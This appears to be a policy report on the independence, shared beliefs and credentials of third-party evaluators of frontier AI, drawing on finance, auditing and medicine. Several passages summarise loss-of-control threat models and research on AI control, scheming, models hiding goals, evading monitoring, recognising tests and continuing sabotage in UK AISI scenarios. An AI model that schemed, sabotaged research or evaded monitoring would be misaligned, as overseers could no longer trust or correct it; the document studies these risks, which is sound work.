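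METR's reviews of Anthropic are some evidence against this. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's criticism of its February 2026 risk report, but METR still gave embarrassing details of the staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic had followed up individually with the five of 16 respondents who did not at first choose the lowest-risk answer, and METR warned that this could push people towards answers that made the model look less capable. In its August review, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold.

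But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low in February and low in the summer, as it had in 2025. These agreements don't tell us much, because an honest evaluator would have reached the same conclusion if the risk was low. A better test would be a model that METR considered too dangerous to use but Anthropic wanted to keep using. So far, METR has shown that it will criticise a company's reasoning in public, but not that it will oppose a decision worth billions of dollars.

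People who defend this movement between jobs usually say there is nobody else to hire. Kalkar and colleagues agree that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with frontier company staff. Financial regulators have long faced the same difficulty, because the people who best understand a trading desk have usually worked on one.

Evidence from finance partly supports this defence. Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement cases than their colleagues, perhaps because a reputation for skill gets them hired. But Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that analysts at credit rating agencies gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. Law firms hire former SEC lawyers for their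 ability, whereas a rated company benefits directly from the analyst's rating. An evaluator discussing a job with the developer they are assessing is closer to the rating analyst.

Although scarcity can justify hiring Cunningham from OpenAI, it can't justify letting someone assess a company while negotiating a job there, because only a few people are in that position at any one time and replacing them on a single project takes little effort.

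### Rating agencies and auditors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could take its business to another. Each agency therefore knew that a strict grade would cost it the fee without keeping the security off the market. Investors relied on the grades, and when house prices fell, many of the securities lost most of their value. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that one agency, Moody's, rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

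The Illinois law has some of the same weakness, though it bars financial ties beyond the fee. The strength of the temptation will depend on how many auditors qualify. If only two or three do, a developer can't shop around much, but each auditor will find it hard to give up such a large client.

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie write that Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the SEC oversees its budget.

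Kalkar and colleagues take the PCAOB, the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, as a model for paying AI evaluators, but the model fits less closely than it seems to. The compulsory fee funds the board, not the auditors. Companies still select and pay their own auditors, although a committee of independent directors now makes the choice. The American reform left the auditors' main conflict of interest in place and added an inspector without that conflict.

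That has helped but has not solved the problem. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, though they deliberately choose some of the riskier ones. The board has also had trouble with staff leaving for the firms it inspects. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. It paid a $50 million penalty for this in 2019. AI evaluators have no equivalent inspector. If they get one, it will recruit from the same small pool and will need its own rules about which staff can leave for which employers.

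### What a small labour market can bear

The least burdensome remedy is fuller disclosure, which would not stop anyone from working. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and a similar question in AEF-1 would have required disclosure of Cunningham's job and any consulting in that period. Disclosure should also cover exit agreements, close relationships, donors' investments and discussions about future jobs.

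Recusal is more burdensome, but how much more depends mostly on how broad the rule is. Suppose an evaluator has 30 staff, six of whom joined in the past year, two from each of three developers. If they can't assess their former employer for a year, 28 people are still available for any one company. If they can't assess *any* frontier developer, 24 are left. If the rule also excludes everyone with a close friend at the company, it might remove half the staff, including those who know the company best. A field this small can manage the first rule and probably the second, but not the third.

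Medicine offers a compromise. As Bak-Coleman describes the rules of two American heart associations, a panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on recommendations that the tie affects. An evaluator who used to work at Anthropic could likewise explain how the company's training systems fit together and leave the judgment about risk to others.

Cooling-off periods after people leave are harder to impose. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they examined, and British civil service rules can delay senior officials' moves for up to two years. METR could not easily impose such a wait by contract because California, where it is based, voids most agreements that stop former employees from working elsewhere. Developers could promise individually not to hire anyone who had recently assessed them, but a legislature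 would have to make the rule binding. The rule should cover only the people who led an assessment, and only the company they assessed, because a two-year ban on joining any developer would discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

Limits on the other services evaluators can sell may reduce the number of organisations that can afford to employ them, though not the number of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Under such a rule, Apollo could still sell Watcher to banks or software firms, but it could not both sell it to OpenAI and evaluate OpenAI. Accenture would almost certainly keep its partnership with Anthropic and give up the evaluations, which would do little damage to public trust.

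A pooled fund is the only one of these remedies that addresses the fee itself. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. Large American companies pay their auditors similar amounts. Assessors would also have to move on from a company after a set period, which would be difficult while so few people are qualified.

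Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, but would start it through the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers founded. Contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessment could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board's first six years, but the board still needs Meta to add more money.

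Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment into the fund compulsory and keeping both companies and evaluators out of its governance. This is a better design, but a legislature would have to impose it on companies that would rather choose their own evaluators. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate new securities, but the final law left the decision to the SEC, which never set up the board.

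Research funded by industry can still reach conclusions that industry dislikes. The US government and vehicle makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and has separate committees to oversee its research and review the findings. Industry groups had attacked a study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. In 2000 the institute reanalysed the study and confirmed its main result.

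The institute could draw on scientists from many universities, but a fund for AI assessments would at first have only a handful of organisations to choose from, most of them connected to the same developers and donors. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore reserve part of the money for training and new entrants. Until those grants produce more evaluators, the fund could stop a developer from choosing its preferred evaluator but would often have to appoint the same people.

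## Whether evaluators share the beliefs of alignment researchers

The few organisations that a common fund could appoint often share donors, offices and former employers, and some critics think they also share a worldview. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva argued that evaluators and frontier company staff often belong to "similar schools of thought" about AI risk (quoted by Kalkar and colleagues). This could create an ideological "monoculture" in which evaluators examine companies less critically.

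The company staff whom evaluators know best are often alignment researchers, many of whom fear that people will lose control of a capable AI system. Some people with the same fear complain that evaluators share it but avoid saying so. Haas's four features of an epistemic community (values, causal beliefs, tests of evidence and policy aims) can be used to check how much evaluators and alignment researchers agree.

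### What the monoculture claim covers

The claim is a warning about a tendency, and Kalkar and colleagues repeat it without figures. It comes from inside the field, because the Center for Democracy and Technology belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) places many of the forum's twelve members in an ecosystem that grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI catastrophe as one of its main causes, but he names the center as an exception. He has little sympathy with that cause and dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank".

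His evidence is mostly about funding and careers. A shared donor is some evidence of shared belief, since a foundation that fears an AI takeover is unlikely to fund people who think it's a fantasy. But it doesn't show how strongly the staff hold that belief, or whether they would reach different verdicts without it.

The direction of any bias also depends on what evaluators and company staff agree about. Evaluators who agree that the company is managing its risks well may be too lenient. Those who agree that an AI takeover is the main danger may be harsh but never think to check whether the same model rejects disabled job applicants. Friendships and job offers mainly raise concerns about leniency. Mission statements and publications are better evidence of which risks evaluators care about.

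### Values and the word "extinction"

Apollo Research says it wants its research and tools to reduce or prevent the development of AI systems that could pose "catastrophic risks to humanity". METR's mission is to develop scientific ways of assessing catastrophic risks from AI systems' autonomous abilities. Most alignment researchers would readily endorse either statement. The AI Security Institute's mission is to give governments "an empirical understanding" of how safe frontier AI is, which even a minister who considered an AI takeover absurd could support.

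The critic who attacked evaluations on LessWrong wanted blunter language. The critic searched Google for "extinction" and found no results on UK AISI's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. They think evaluation groups are therefore ideal for employees and funders who care about extinction but don't want to say so publicly.

The critic has a point about the vocabulary, although a word count is a crude measure and Apollo's phrase "catastrophic risks to humanity" makes its concern fairly clear. In the Illinois law, a catastrophe can be an incident that kills or seriously injures just over 50 people, whereas human extinction would kill about 8 billion. A legislator could vote for tests of "catastrophic risk" without realising that some of the testers have extinction in mind.

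Evaluators also have good reason to be cautious, because no test measures the probability of extinction. A test can show that a model found a way around its monitoring, and an evaluator who reports only that is staying within the evidence. At UK AISI, civil service rules also limit what staff can say. An employer's silence about extinction risk is therefore weak evidence about what its staff believe.

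Several prominent evaluators spoke more frankly about AI risk before they took their jobs. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, argued in an essay that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to an AI takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in April 2023. A year later he became head of AI safety at the US institute.

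Christiano had also written a well-known 2018 alignment paper with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, which proposed that two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Irving went on to lead research at UK AISI, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic. All three have since worked on evaluating or building frontier models.

Some evaluators, such as Irving and Christiano, are themselves alignment researchers. Other evaluators may not all share their views. A virologist at SecureBio may have joined out of concern about pandemics, and a security specialist whom UK AISI hired from an intelligence agency may worry mostly about hackers.

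### Evaluators who put other harms first

Kalkar and colleagues, of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, write that evaluation cannot be left to frontier companies and one "ideological camp alone". They want evaluators to examine whether systems are reliable, secure and accessible, how they affect jobs and public services, and who bears the costs.

One of their examples is the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its own automated system. The agency couldn't give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits. The system had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. It had none of the dangerous abilities METR looks for, and a test of its capabilities would have missed the problem.

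Far more people work in algorithmic auditing, the older practice of checking automated decisions for bias and other harms, than test frontier models. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit AI or do closely related work. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK offer AI assurance, about 80 of them as specialists. Many of the people doing this work may never have thought much about loss of control. "Monoculture" is therefore a plausible description of the groups that test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, but a poor description of AI evaluation in general.

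The two groups' concerns have also started to overlap. Kalkar and colleagues begin their case for independent evaluation with the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which METR and Apollo would count as early signs of loss of control. Such break-ins can also cause everyday harms, such as leaked hospital records, regardless of why the agents broke in.

### How people could lose control

Alignment researchers disagree about the details, but a common account of how people could lose control of AI goes like this:

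1. Training rewards a model for behaviour that scores well, which may differ from what its developers wanted.
2. A capable model may therefore acquire goals that nobody intended.
3. The model can pursue many such goals more effectively if nobody corrects it, so it has a reason to behave well while people are watching.
4. When models do much of the work of AI research, a model with such goals can tamper with its successors, and people have less time to notice.

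METR's recommendations follow this account closely. METR divides the assessment of loss of control into alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. It assesses alignment by looking at incidents inside the company and at whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse. It assesses control by asking whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm undetected. Control in this sense means keeping a model from causing harm even if the model is trying to. Redwood Research, where Buck Shlegeris works, developed it as a branch of alignment research.

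In June 2026 Apollo Research mapped how an AI company's use of AI in its own research could lead to loss of control. It has also argued that deception undermines other tests. If a model can mislead its testers, a reassuring result on cyberattacks may be false, so even an evaluator who cares only about cyberattacks has a reason to study scheming.

UK AISI has tested part of the fourth step directly by having models play the role of research agents working inside a frontier AI company. One set of tests checked whether a model would continue sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. The institute urged caution in interpreting the results, because the models are increasingly aware of being tested and the scenarios cover only some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

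Running such a test shows that the institute takes the hypothesis seriously, but people also test hypotheses they doubt. The directors' letter to Andy Burnham is better evidence of belief, because its warning about current safety methods is close to what alignment researchers have argued for years.

METR, Apollo and at least part of UK AISI agree with alignment researchers about how things could go wrong. They may disagree about how likely that is, but alignment researchers also disagree widely among themselves. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, sent a short survey to 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. He asked for the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended. The median of the 44 replies was 30%, with some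 under 5% and others over 90%.

METR's published conclusions are also much narrower than alignment researchers' full account. Someone who expects human extinction and someone who expects an expensive security incident could both accept its Frontier Risk Report's conclusions about small rogue deployments.

### What counts as evidence

Alignment researchers often reason about systems that do not exist yet, or train a small model to misbehave so they can study how it does so. Evaluators need results about the particular model or company they are judging. According to the AI Security Institute, the international network of institutes considers it good practice to take steps including estimating uncertainty, testing models with realistic software around them and paying attention to different languages and cultures, and a statistician with no interest in alignment would recommend much of this too.

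The network's institutes have discussed with industry whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, as UK AISI's do, but they have not settled the question. Many alignment researchers would find that surprising, because a test score is hard to interpret without some idea of how the ability being tested could cause damage. The disagreement suggests that safety institutes do not all share the same standards for evidence with each other, let alone with alignment researchers.

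Evaluators who look for scheming are closer to alignment research. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accepts that black-box tests, in which evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, have been valuable as a preliminary check. It argues that these tests are no longer enough for behaviour such as deception, and that evaluators need to look inside the model to assess it.

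METR's remark that it might worry more about models that misbehave much less than GPT-5.6 Sol depends even more clearly on prior belief. A financial auditor who found fewer errors than last year would normally be pleased. METR's inference makes sense if you already think a capable model may conceal its goals, but otherwise looks perverse. Evaluators could reduce this dependence by publishing, before they test a model, which results would reassure them.

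Evaluators of deployed systems want a different kind of evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a finding should apply only to a particular service, version, group of users and setting. An evaluator should not extend it to another workplace or country, or to a developer or family of models in general. By that standard, METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up would not count as verification. Kalkar and colleagues also cite an accessibility testing framework that calls for disabled people on red teams and for trials in homes, workplaces and public spaces.

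The two groups differ partly because they study different harms. Wrongful benefit decisions happen often enough to count and compare across systems. METR can't estimate the risk of an AI takeover by counting cases, so it has to infer the risk from what models can do and how well companies monitor them. Field trials are better evidence where they are possible, but they can't replace this kind of inference.

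Some disagreements do not follow this division. Shlegeris wants to keep fact-finding and analysis apart, and he thinks *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is one of the papers that confuse them. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, he also sees little use in having the organisation that makes the overall assessment employ the specialists who try to break into a company's systems. AVERI's assurance levels rise as auditors rely less on the company's word, whereas Shlegeris expects companies to supply most of the facts. He is only one alignment researcher, but he and AVERI disagree on this basic question of evidence even though both take loss of control seriously.

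Groves and colleagues found similar disagreements when they interviewed people who work in AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that their purpose was to establish whether AI systems and their developers are trustworthy, but they defined "evaluation" differently. Several with experience in fields like finance, where "audit" has a specific regulatory meaning, objected to using the word loosely. Others found the word useful for explaining their services to clients.

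### Audits, pauses and bans

Evaluators largely agree that outsiders should check frontier developers and that governments should require these checks. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that auditors can catch risks that others miss, share expertise, make companies more transparent to regulators and advise on policy. It also warns that audits can create false confidence or help a company look safer than it is, and that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. According to Apollo Research, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the Senate in September 2026 that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception.

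Many kinds of people support audits, so we can't infer much about someone's views on loss of control from their support. Besides evaluators, *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products; the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI; and the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology. An insurer has good commercial reasons to want audits even if it is only worried about lawsuits.

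Even in 2023, experts largely agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission third-party audits of their models. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, published that year, surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 proposed practices for these companies, and 98% of the 51 respondents at least somewhat agreed with this one. Respondents closer to the companies' technology tended to endorse the practices more strongly.

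Attitudes to a pause or ban are much more informative, and alignment researchers are divided on this question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many other alignment researchers work at companies that are trying to build superintelligent AI. METR and Apollo do not campaign for a ban, and UK AISI leaves such decisions to ministers.

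Their staff may still support a pause. In October 2023, Christiano wrote that if the world were united on reducing catastrophic risk, a long and well-enforced global pause would reduce it significantly further. He still supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop building more capable models if it finds dangerous abilities that it can't yet protect against. METR, then called ARC Evals, had promoted these policies a month earlier, partly because they might appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

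An evaluator can therefore prefer a pause and work full-time on audits without contradiction. A pause would also need inspectors to check that companies were obeying it, and Amodei made a similar argument for embedding evaluators. The LessWrong critic objects to the evaluators' priorities, arguing that if staff at these organisations think a ban is necessary, their silence deprives the campaign for a ban of some of its most credible supporters.

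Yet speaking up could make evaluators less credible. Kalkar and colleagues want neutrality to be an explicit professional requirement. Evaluators could keep their values and opinions but should not start work with a preferred finding, and the verification organisations that employ them should not decide which risks deserve regulation. A developer or a judge could easily dismiss an unfavourable report by an evaluator that was campaigning to ban the developer's product.

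This kind of neutrality conflicts with Haas's fourth feature, a shared policy enterprise, because an organisation that left policy entirely to others would not have one. METR and Apollo have not gone that far, since both recommend policies and testify to legislators. UK AISI comes closer, though its directors' warning to the prime minister was clearly meant to influence what he did. If the law eventually makes evaluators behave more like financial auditors, their staff may still share alignment researchers' aims while their employers say less about those aims.

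### What a survey would have to ask

No published survey appears to compare evaluators with alignment researchers on these beliefs. Researchers have asked both groups about other topics, or wider groups about similar ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people about how they audit algorithms and what obstacles they face. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) draws on interviews with 34 people in seven countries about their motives, methods and difficulties. The interviewees for *Evaluation Cards* (2026) include someone who runs evaluations at a North American government agency and the head of an evaluation team at a European one, but the interviews were about how people interpret test results.

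*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is closer in subject because it asked 272 experts to rate the risks of AI, between September and November 2025. It used a three-round Delphi process, in which participants answer, see everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons, and can then revise their ratings. For questions about who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it, the researchers counted a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

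A Delphi study is good for finding out what experts can agree on after hearing each other's reasons. It is less suitable for detecting a monoculture, because participants tend to move toward the group's answers once they see them. Only the first round would show how much they agreed beforehand.

A better survey would include evaluators of frontier models, evaluators of deployed systems, and alignment researchers inside and outside the companies. It would also need machine-learning researchers who do not work on safety, to show which beliefs are simply common in the field. Each of Haas's features would need at least one question on which people with different views would answer differently:

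| Feature | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Values | How would you divide $100 million between preventing human extinction, preventing attacks that kill thousands, and reducing harms that AI already causes? |
| Causal beliefs | How likely is it that by 2030 a model trained with current methods will secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend? |
| Tests of evidence | A model passes every sabotage test, but in a third of the runs it writes that it may be in a test. How far do the results reassure you? |
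| Policy aims | Would you support compulsory audits, a pause if an audit finds a serious danger, or a ban whatever the audits find? |

The analysis should compare the spread of answers in each group as well as the averages. Suppose ten evaluators all put the chance of losing control at 20%, while five alignment researchers say 1% and five say 39%. Both groups average 20%, even though the evaluators all agree and the researchers are sharply divided.

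For the survey, 100 answers from each group would be enough to distinguish a group in which 60% support a pause from one in which 40% do. They would not be enough to detect a gap of five points, because the margin of error on a difference between two percentages would be about 14 points. Getting 100 frontier evaluators to answer would be difficult, since METR and UK AISI together don't have many more than 100 technical staff. The number of people who responded to *Who Audits the Auditors?* was about a third of the number in its catalogue, and people with strong opinions may be the most likely to reply.

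Anonymity would matter more than usual in this survey. A university could hold the answers and publish results only for broad groups, so that nobody could identify a civil servant or the only virologist at a small nonprofit. To test the LessWrong critic's suspicion directly, the survey should also ask people what they think their employer's position is and whether they avoid stating their own views in public.

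Even a complete survey of evaluators' beliefs would not show whether those beliefs affect their verdicts. Forensic scientists have a way of testing this. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues showed five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that each expert had previously judged a match, but led them to think the prints came from a notorious misidentification. Four of the five changed their conclusion.

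Researchers could run a similar experiment with AI evaluators by giving the same transcripts and company documents to METR staff, product-safety inspectors and financial auditors, with enough technical help for everyone to follow them. They would vary only what they told the reviewers about the developer's reputation. If all three groups reached similar verdicts, it would matter less whether evaluators share the same beliefs. If the verdicts differed, the results would show which judgements need a second reviewer from a different background.

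## Standards, training and credentials

A financial auditor has a licence, and a product-safety inspector probably works for an accredited laboratory. METR's staff have neither, because no licence for testing frontier models exists yet. In Wilensky's sequence, training schools come before an association, but evaluators had an association and a written standard within three years and still have few courses. Nobody can yet bar a bad evaluator from the work.

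### The AI Evaluator Forum

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It launched the Forum publicly in San Diego in December 2025. Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI who is now Transluce's head of governance, also spoke.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members: Transluce, those four, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and a Princeton University project that tests AI agents. Apollo and the government institutes were not among the founders.

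The Forum's twelve current members are all organisations, whereas medical and accounting bodies admit individuals. This matters most when something goes wrong, because an evaluator who left a Forum member after falsifying a result could start again at a lab that had never joined, whereas a doctor's professional record follows them between hospitals.

### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum released its first standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), on 4 December 2025. It covers the conditions evaluators work under rather than their methods, so an evaluation could meet the standard and still use a bad test. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves.

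Three of its requirements concern independence:

- **Control (2.2).** The company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy for its independent evaluations, and follow it.
- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation in question.

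Only the first of these forbids a relationship. The second permits very different policies, for example on donations. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to be consistent with requirement 2.3, allows them. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was given as unrestricted donations, and neither company paid Transluce directly.

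Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures. But it got almost a third of its 2025 income from people who work for OpenAI's main rival, and it is now assessing OpenAI's alignment tests. Readers can use AEF-1 to question this funding, but they have to judge for themselves whether it matters. They may decide it doesn't, since no single donor may have much influence.

METR's own policy has a more demanding test. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. A general question like this can catch conflicts that nobody thought to put on a checklist. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical extreme case that no specific question in AEF-1 would reveal, in which a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluation group, and then assesses the company while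 she offers him a job there.

He also points out that medical journal editors have a conflict-of-interest policy about a page long, and that AEF-1 cites almost nothing from outside AI. His explanation for the gaps is convincing, since medicine has been closing the same loopholes for decades and the Forum could have copied the results.

METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted the standard early, according to the AI Evaluator Forum, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* records that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. Adan and colleagues used the standard to study evaluation projects in Africa and found that it fitted some of them imperfectly, because the Forum had designed it for third parties testing developers' systems.

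### Too many standards

In July 2026, the international network of safety institutes, now known as NAAIMES, finished its first best-practice document on AI testing. NAAIMES (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption". The AI Security Institute hopes that agreed practices will make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

In September, OpenAI published its principles for assessors and the Forum published its open letter on embedding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed on the 30th. Apollo wants developers to state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. Groups with different interests have now published five documents in ten months. The EU's AI Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence external evaluators need, and published a report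 on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission).

For *Going pro?*, a July 2025 study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI auditing, model evaluations, technical standards or certification. The interviewees agreed more strongly about the need for consensus standards than about anything else, but disagreed about who should write them. People from several organisations thought their own was best placed to lead.

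They also disagreed about whether a poor standard is better than none. Several criticised ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, because it often requires only that a process exist. One auditor said a company could comply by doing "the littlest amount" or an enormous amount.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors must calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1, an excellent result, even though it would be useless for hiring. Some interviewees still thought the law had helped make audits normal. Others feared that weak standards make audits a formality and discredit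 auditors.

On frontier AI, the second group has the better argument. A hiring audit that measures the wrong thing can be improved next year. But if a standard required developers to "test for scheming" and accepted any test, the developer of a dangerous model could pass with a weak one, and the mistake might be hard to reverse.

### What an evaluator should know

The interviewees named three kinds of knowledge the work requires: technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. Few people have all three, so most interviewees preferred a team of specialists to a generalist who knows a little of each. Such a team also needs people who can explain a legal rule to an engineer or a test result to a lawyer.

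There was no agreement on how to apply this to real systems, or on how much of each kind of knowledge is enough. Some thought people from finance or cybersecurity were best suited to the work because they already knew how to check a company's claims. Others stressed how quickly the technical part changes. One practitioner described the evaluation practices for AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, an evaluator who qualified on chatbots would have had to relearn most of the job within two years.

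Nearly all of them favoured certification, which recognises a person's competence, or accreditation, which recognises an organisation's. They disagreed about who should grant it. BABL AI, which audits algorithms, and ForHumanity, a nonprofit, already train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes. The International Association of Privacy Professionals certifies people in AI governance. Neither METR nor UK AISI requires any of these certificates of the people who test models for it.

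Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks for different specialisms, which suits a field where one person tests hiring software and another tests knowledge of viruses. Their sample was small and drawn mostly from the wider assurance business, so it can show what people disagree about but not how many are on each side.

Even less training is available for frontier work. The International Programme on AI Evaluation, based in Valencia, teaches students to test the capabilities and safety of AI systems. A course like this can give newcomers a shared grounding in measurement, but it can't easily teach the skills METR's staff learn on the job, such as how to question a company about a training run.

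Certificates for evaluators may also mislead the public. In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market. Many of them would probably take "tested by a certified evaluator" to mean that the model itself is certified.

### Why a certificate does not validate a method

A certificate shows that someone has learned the accepted methods, but not that the methods work. American forensic dentistry had a certifying board for decades, and its members testified in criminal trials that a bruise matched a defendant's teeth. In 2015 two dentists, Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty, showed photographs from 100 cases to 39 board-certified specialists. The specialists were unanimous in only four cases about whether the injury was a bite mark at all.

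Medical laboratories guard against this with proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories without telling them the right answer, and scores each result by its distance from that answer:

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ is the accepted value and $\sigma$ is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. Suppose the accepted blood sugar is 5.0 units, the tolerable spread is 0.2, and a laboratory reports 5.5. Its score is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. By convention, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a laboratory that scores 3 or more has to find out what went wrong.

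Evaluators could do something similar with a model that has a planted flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

The result reflects access at least as much as skill. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from a group that promotes independent verification organisations, makes the general point that evaluators' access shapes their whole methodology. A fair proficiency test would therefore have to give every evaluator the same access. It would also need many repeated runs, because the same model can respond differently to the same request, so an evaluator might find or miss a flaw by luck.

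A harder problem is that researchers can plant only the flaws they know how to make. Medical laboratories are tested on real blood, or something close to it, but a goal that researchers train into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Passing would show that an evaluator can find planted goals, but it would be weaker evidence that they can find accidental ones.

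When nobody knows the right answer, laboratories use the participants' average instead. That would work poorly for AI evaluators, because if they had all learned the same mistaken method from the same few organisations, they would all get excellent scores.

Regularly testing evaluators on models with planted flaws would be more useful than an exam. It would also be cheaper than it sounds, because one developer or safety institute could prepare a model and lend it to a dozen groups. The results would give readers of a heavily redacted report a record of how often the evaluator has been right, which they now lack.

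### Four groups that want the work

Frontier evaluators are still working out what they should know, and other occupations claim to have that knowledge already. Abbott described this tactic, in which a group redefines a new problem as a case of something it already handles.

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that ISAE 3000, an accountancy standard for checking things other than financial statements, already fits AI. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for what is being examined, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner who gives an opinion and the people who rely on that opinion. In METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, the company was responsible for what was being examined and took many of the measurements, METR gave the opinion, and the public was meant to rely on it.

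Setting the parties out this way shows how much of the measuring the company did. But practitioners under ISAE 3000 also need suitable criteria to judge against. An accountant checking a company's carbon emissions has published rules for counting them. Nobody has published comparable rules for deciding whether a model's risk of sabotage is "very low". BABL AI partly concedes this in its title, which adds that the field needs "the right content". Writing that content is most of the job, and frontier evaluators are better placed to do it than accountants.

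| Group | Main expertise | Credential | Strongest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model evaluators, such as METR | How capable models behave, and how they might mislead a tester | None | Inside the developers |
| Algorithm auditors, such as BABL AI | Bias and legal compliance in systems already in use | Certificates from their own field | Hiring and other regulated uses |
| Accountants | Evidence, internal controls and independence | State licences | Legislation |
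| Consultancies, such as Accenture | Large projects for large organisations | None specific to evaluation | Existing clients |

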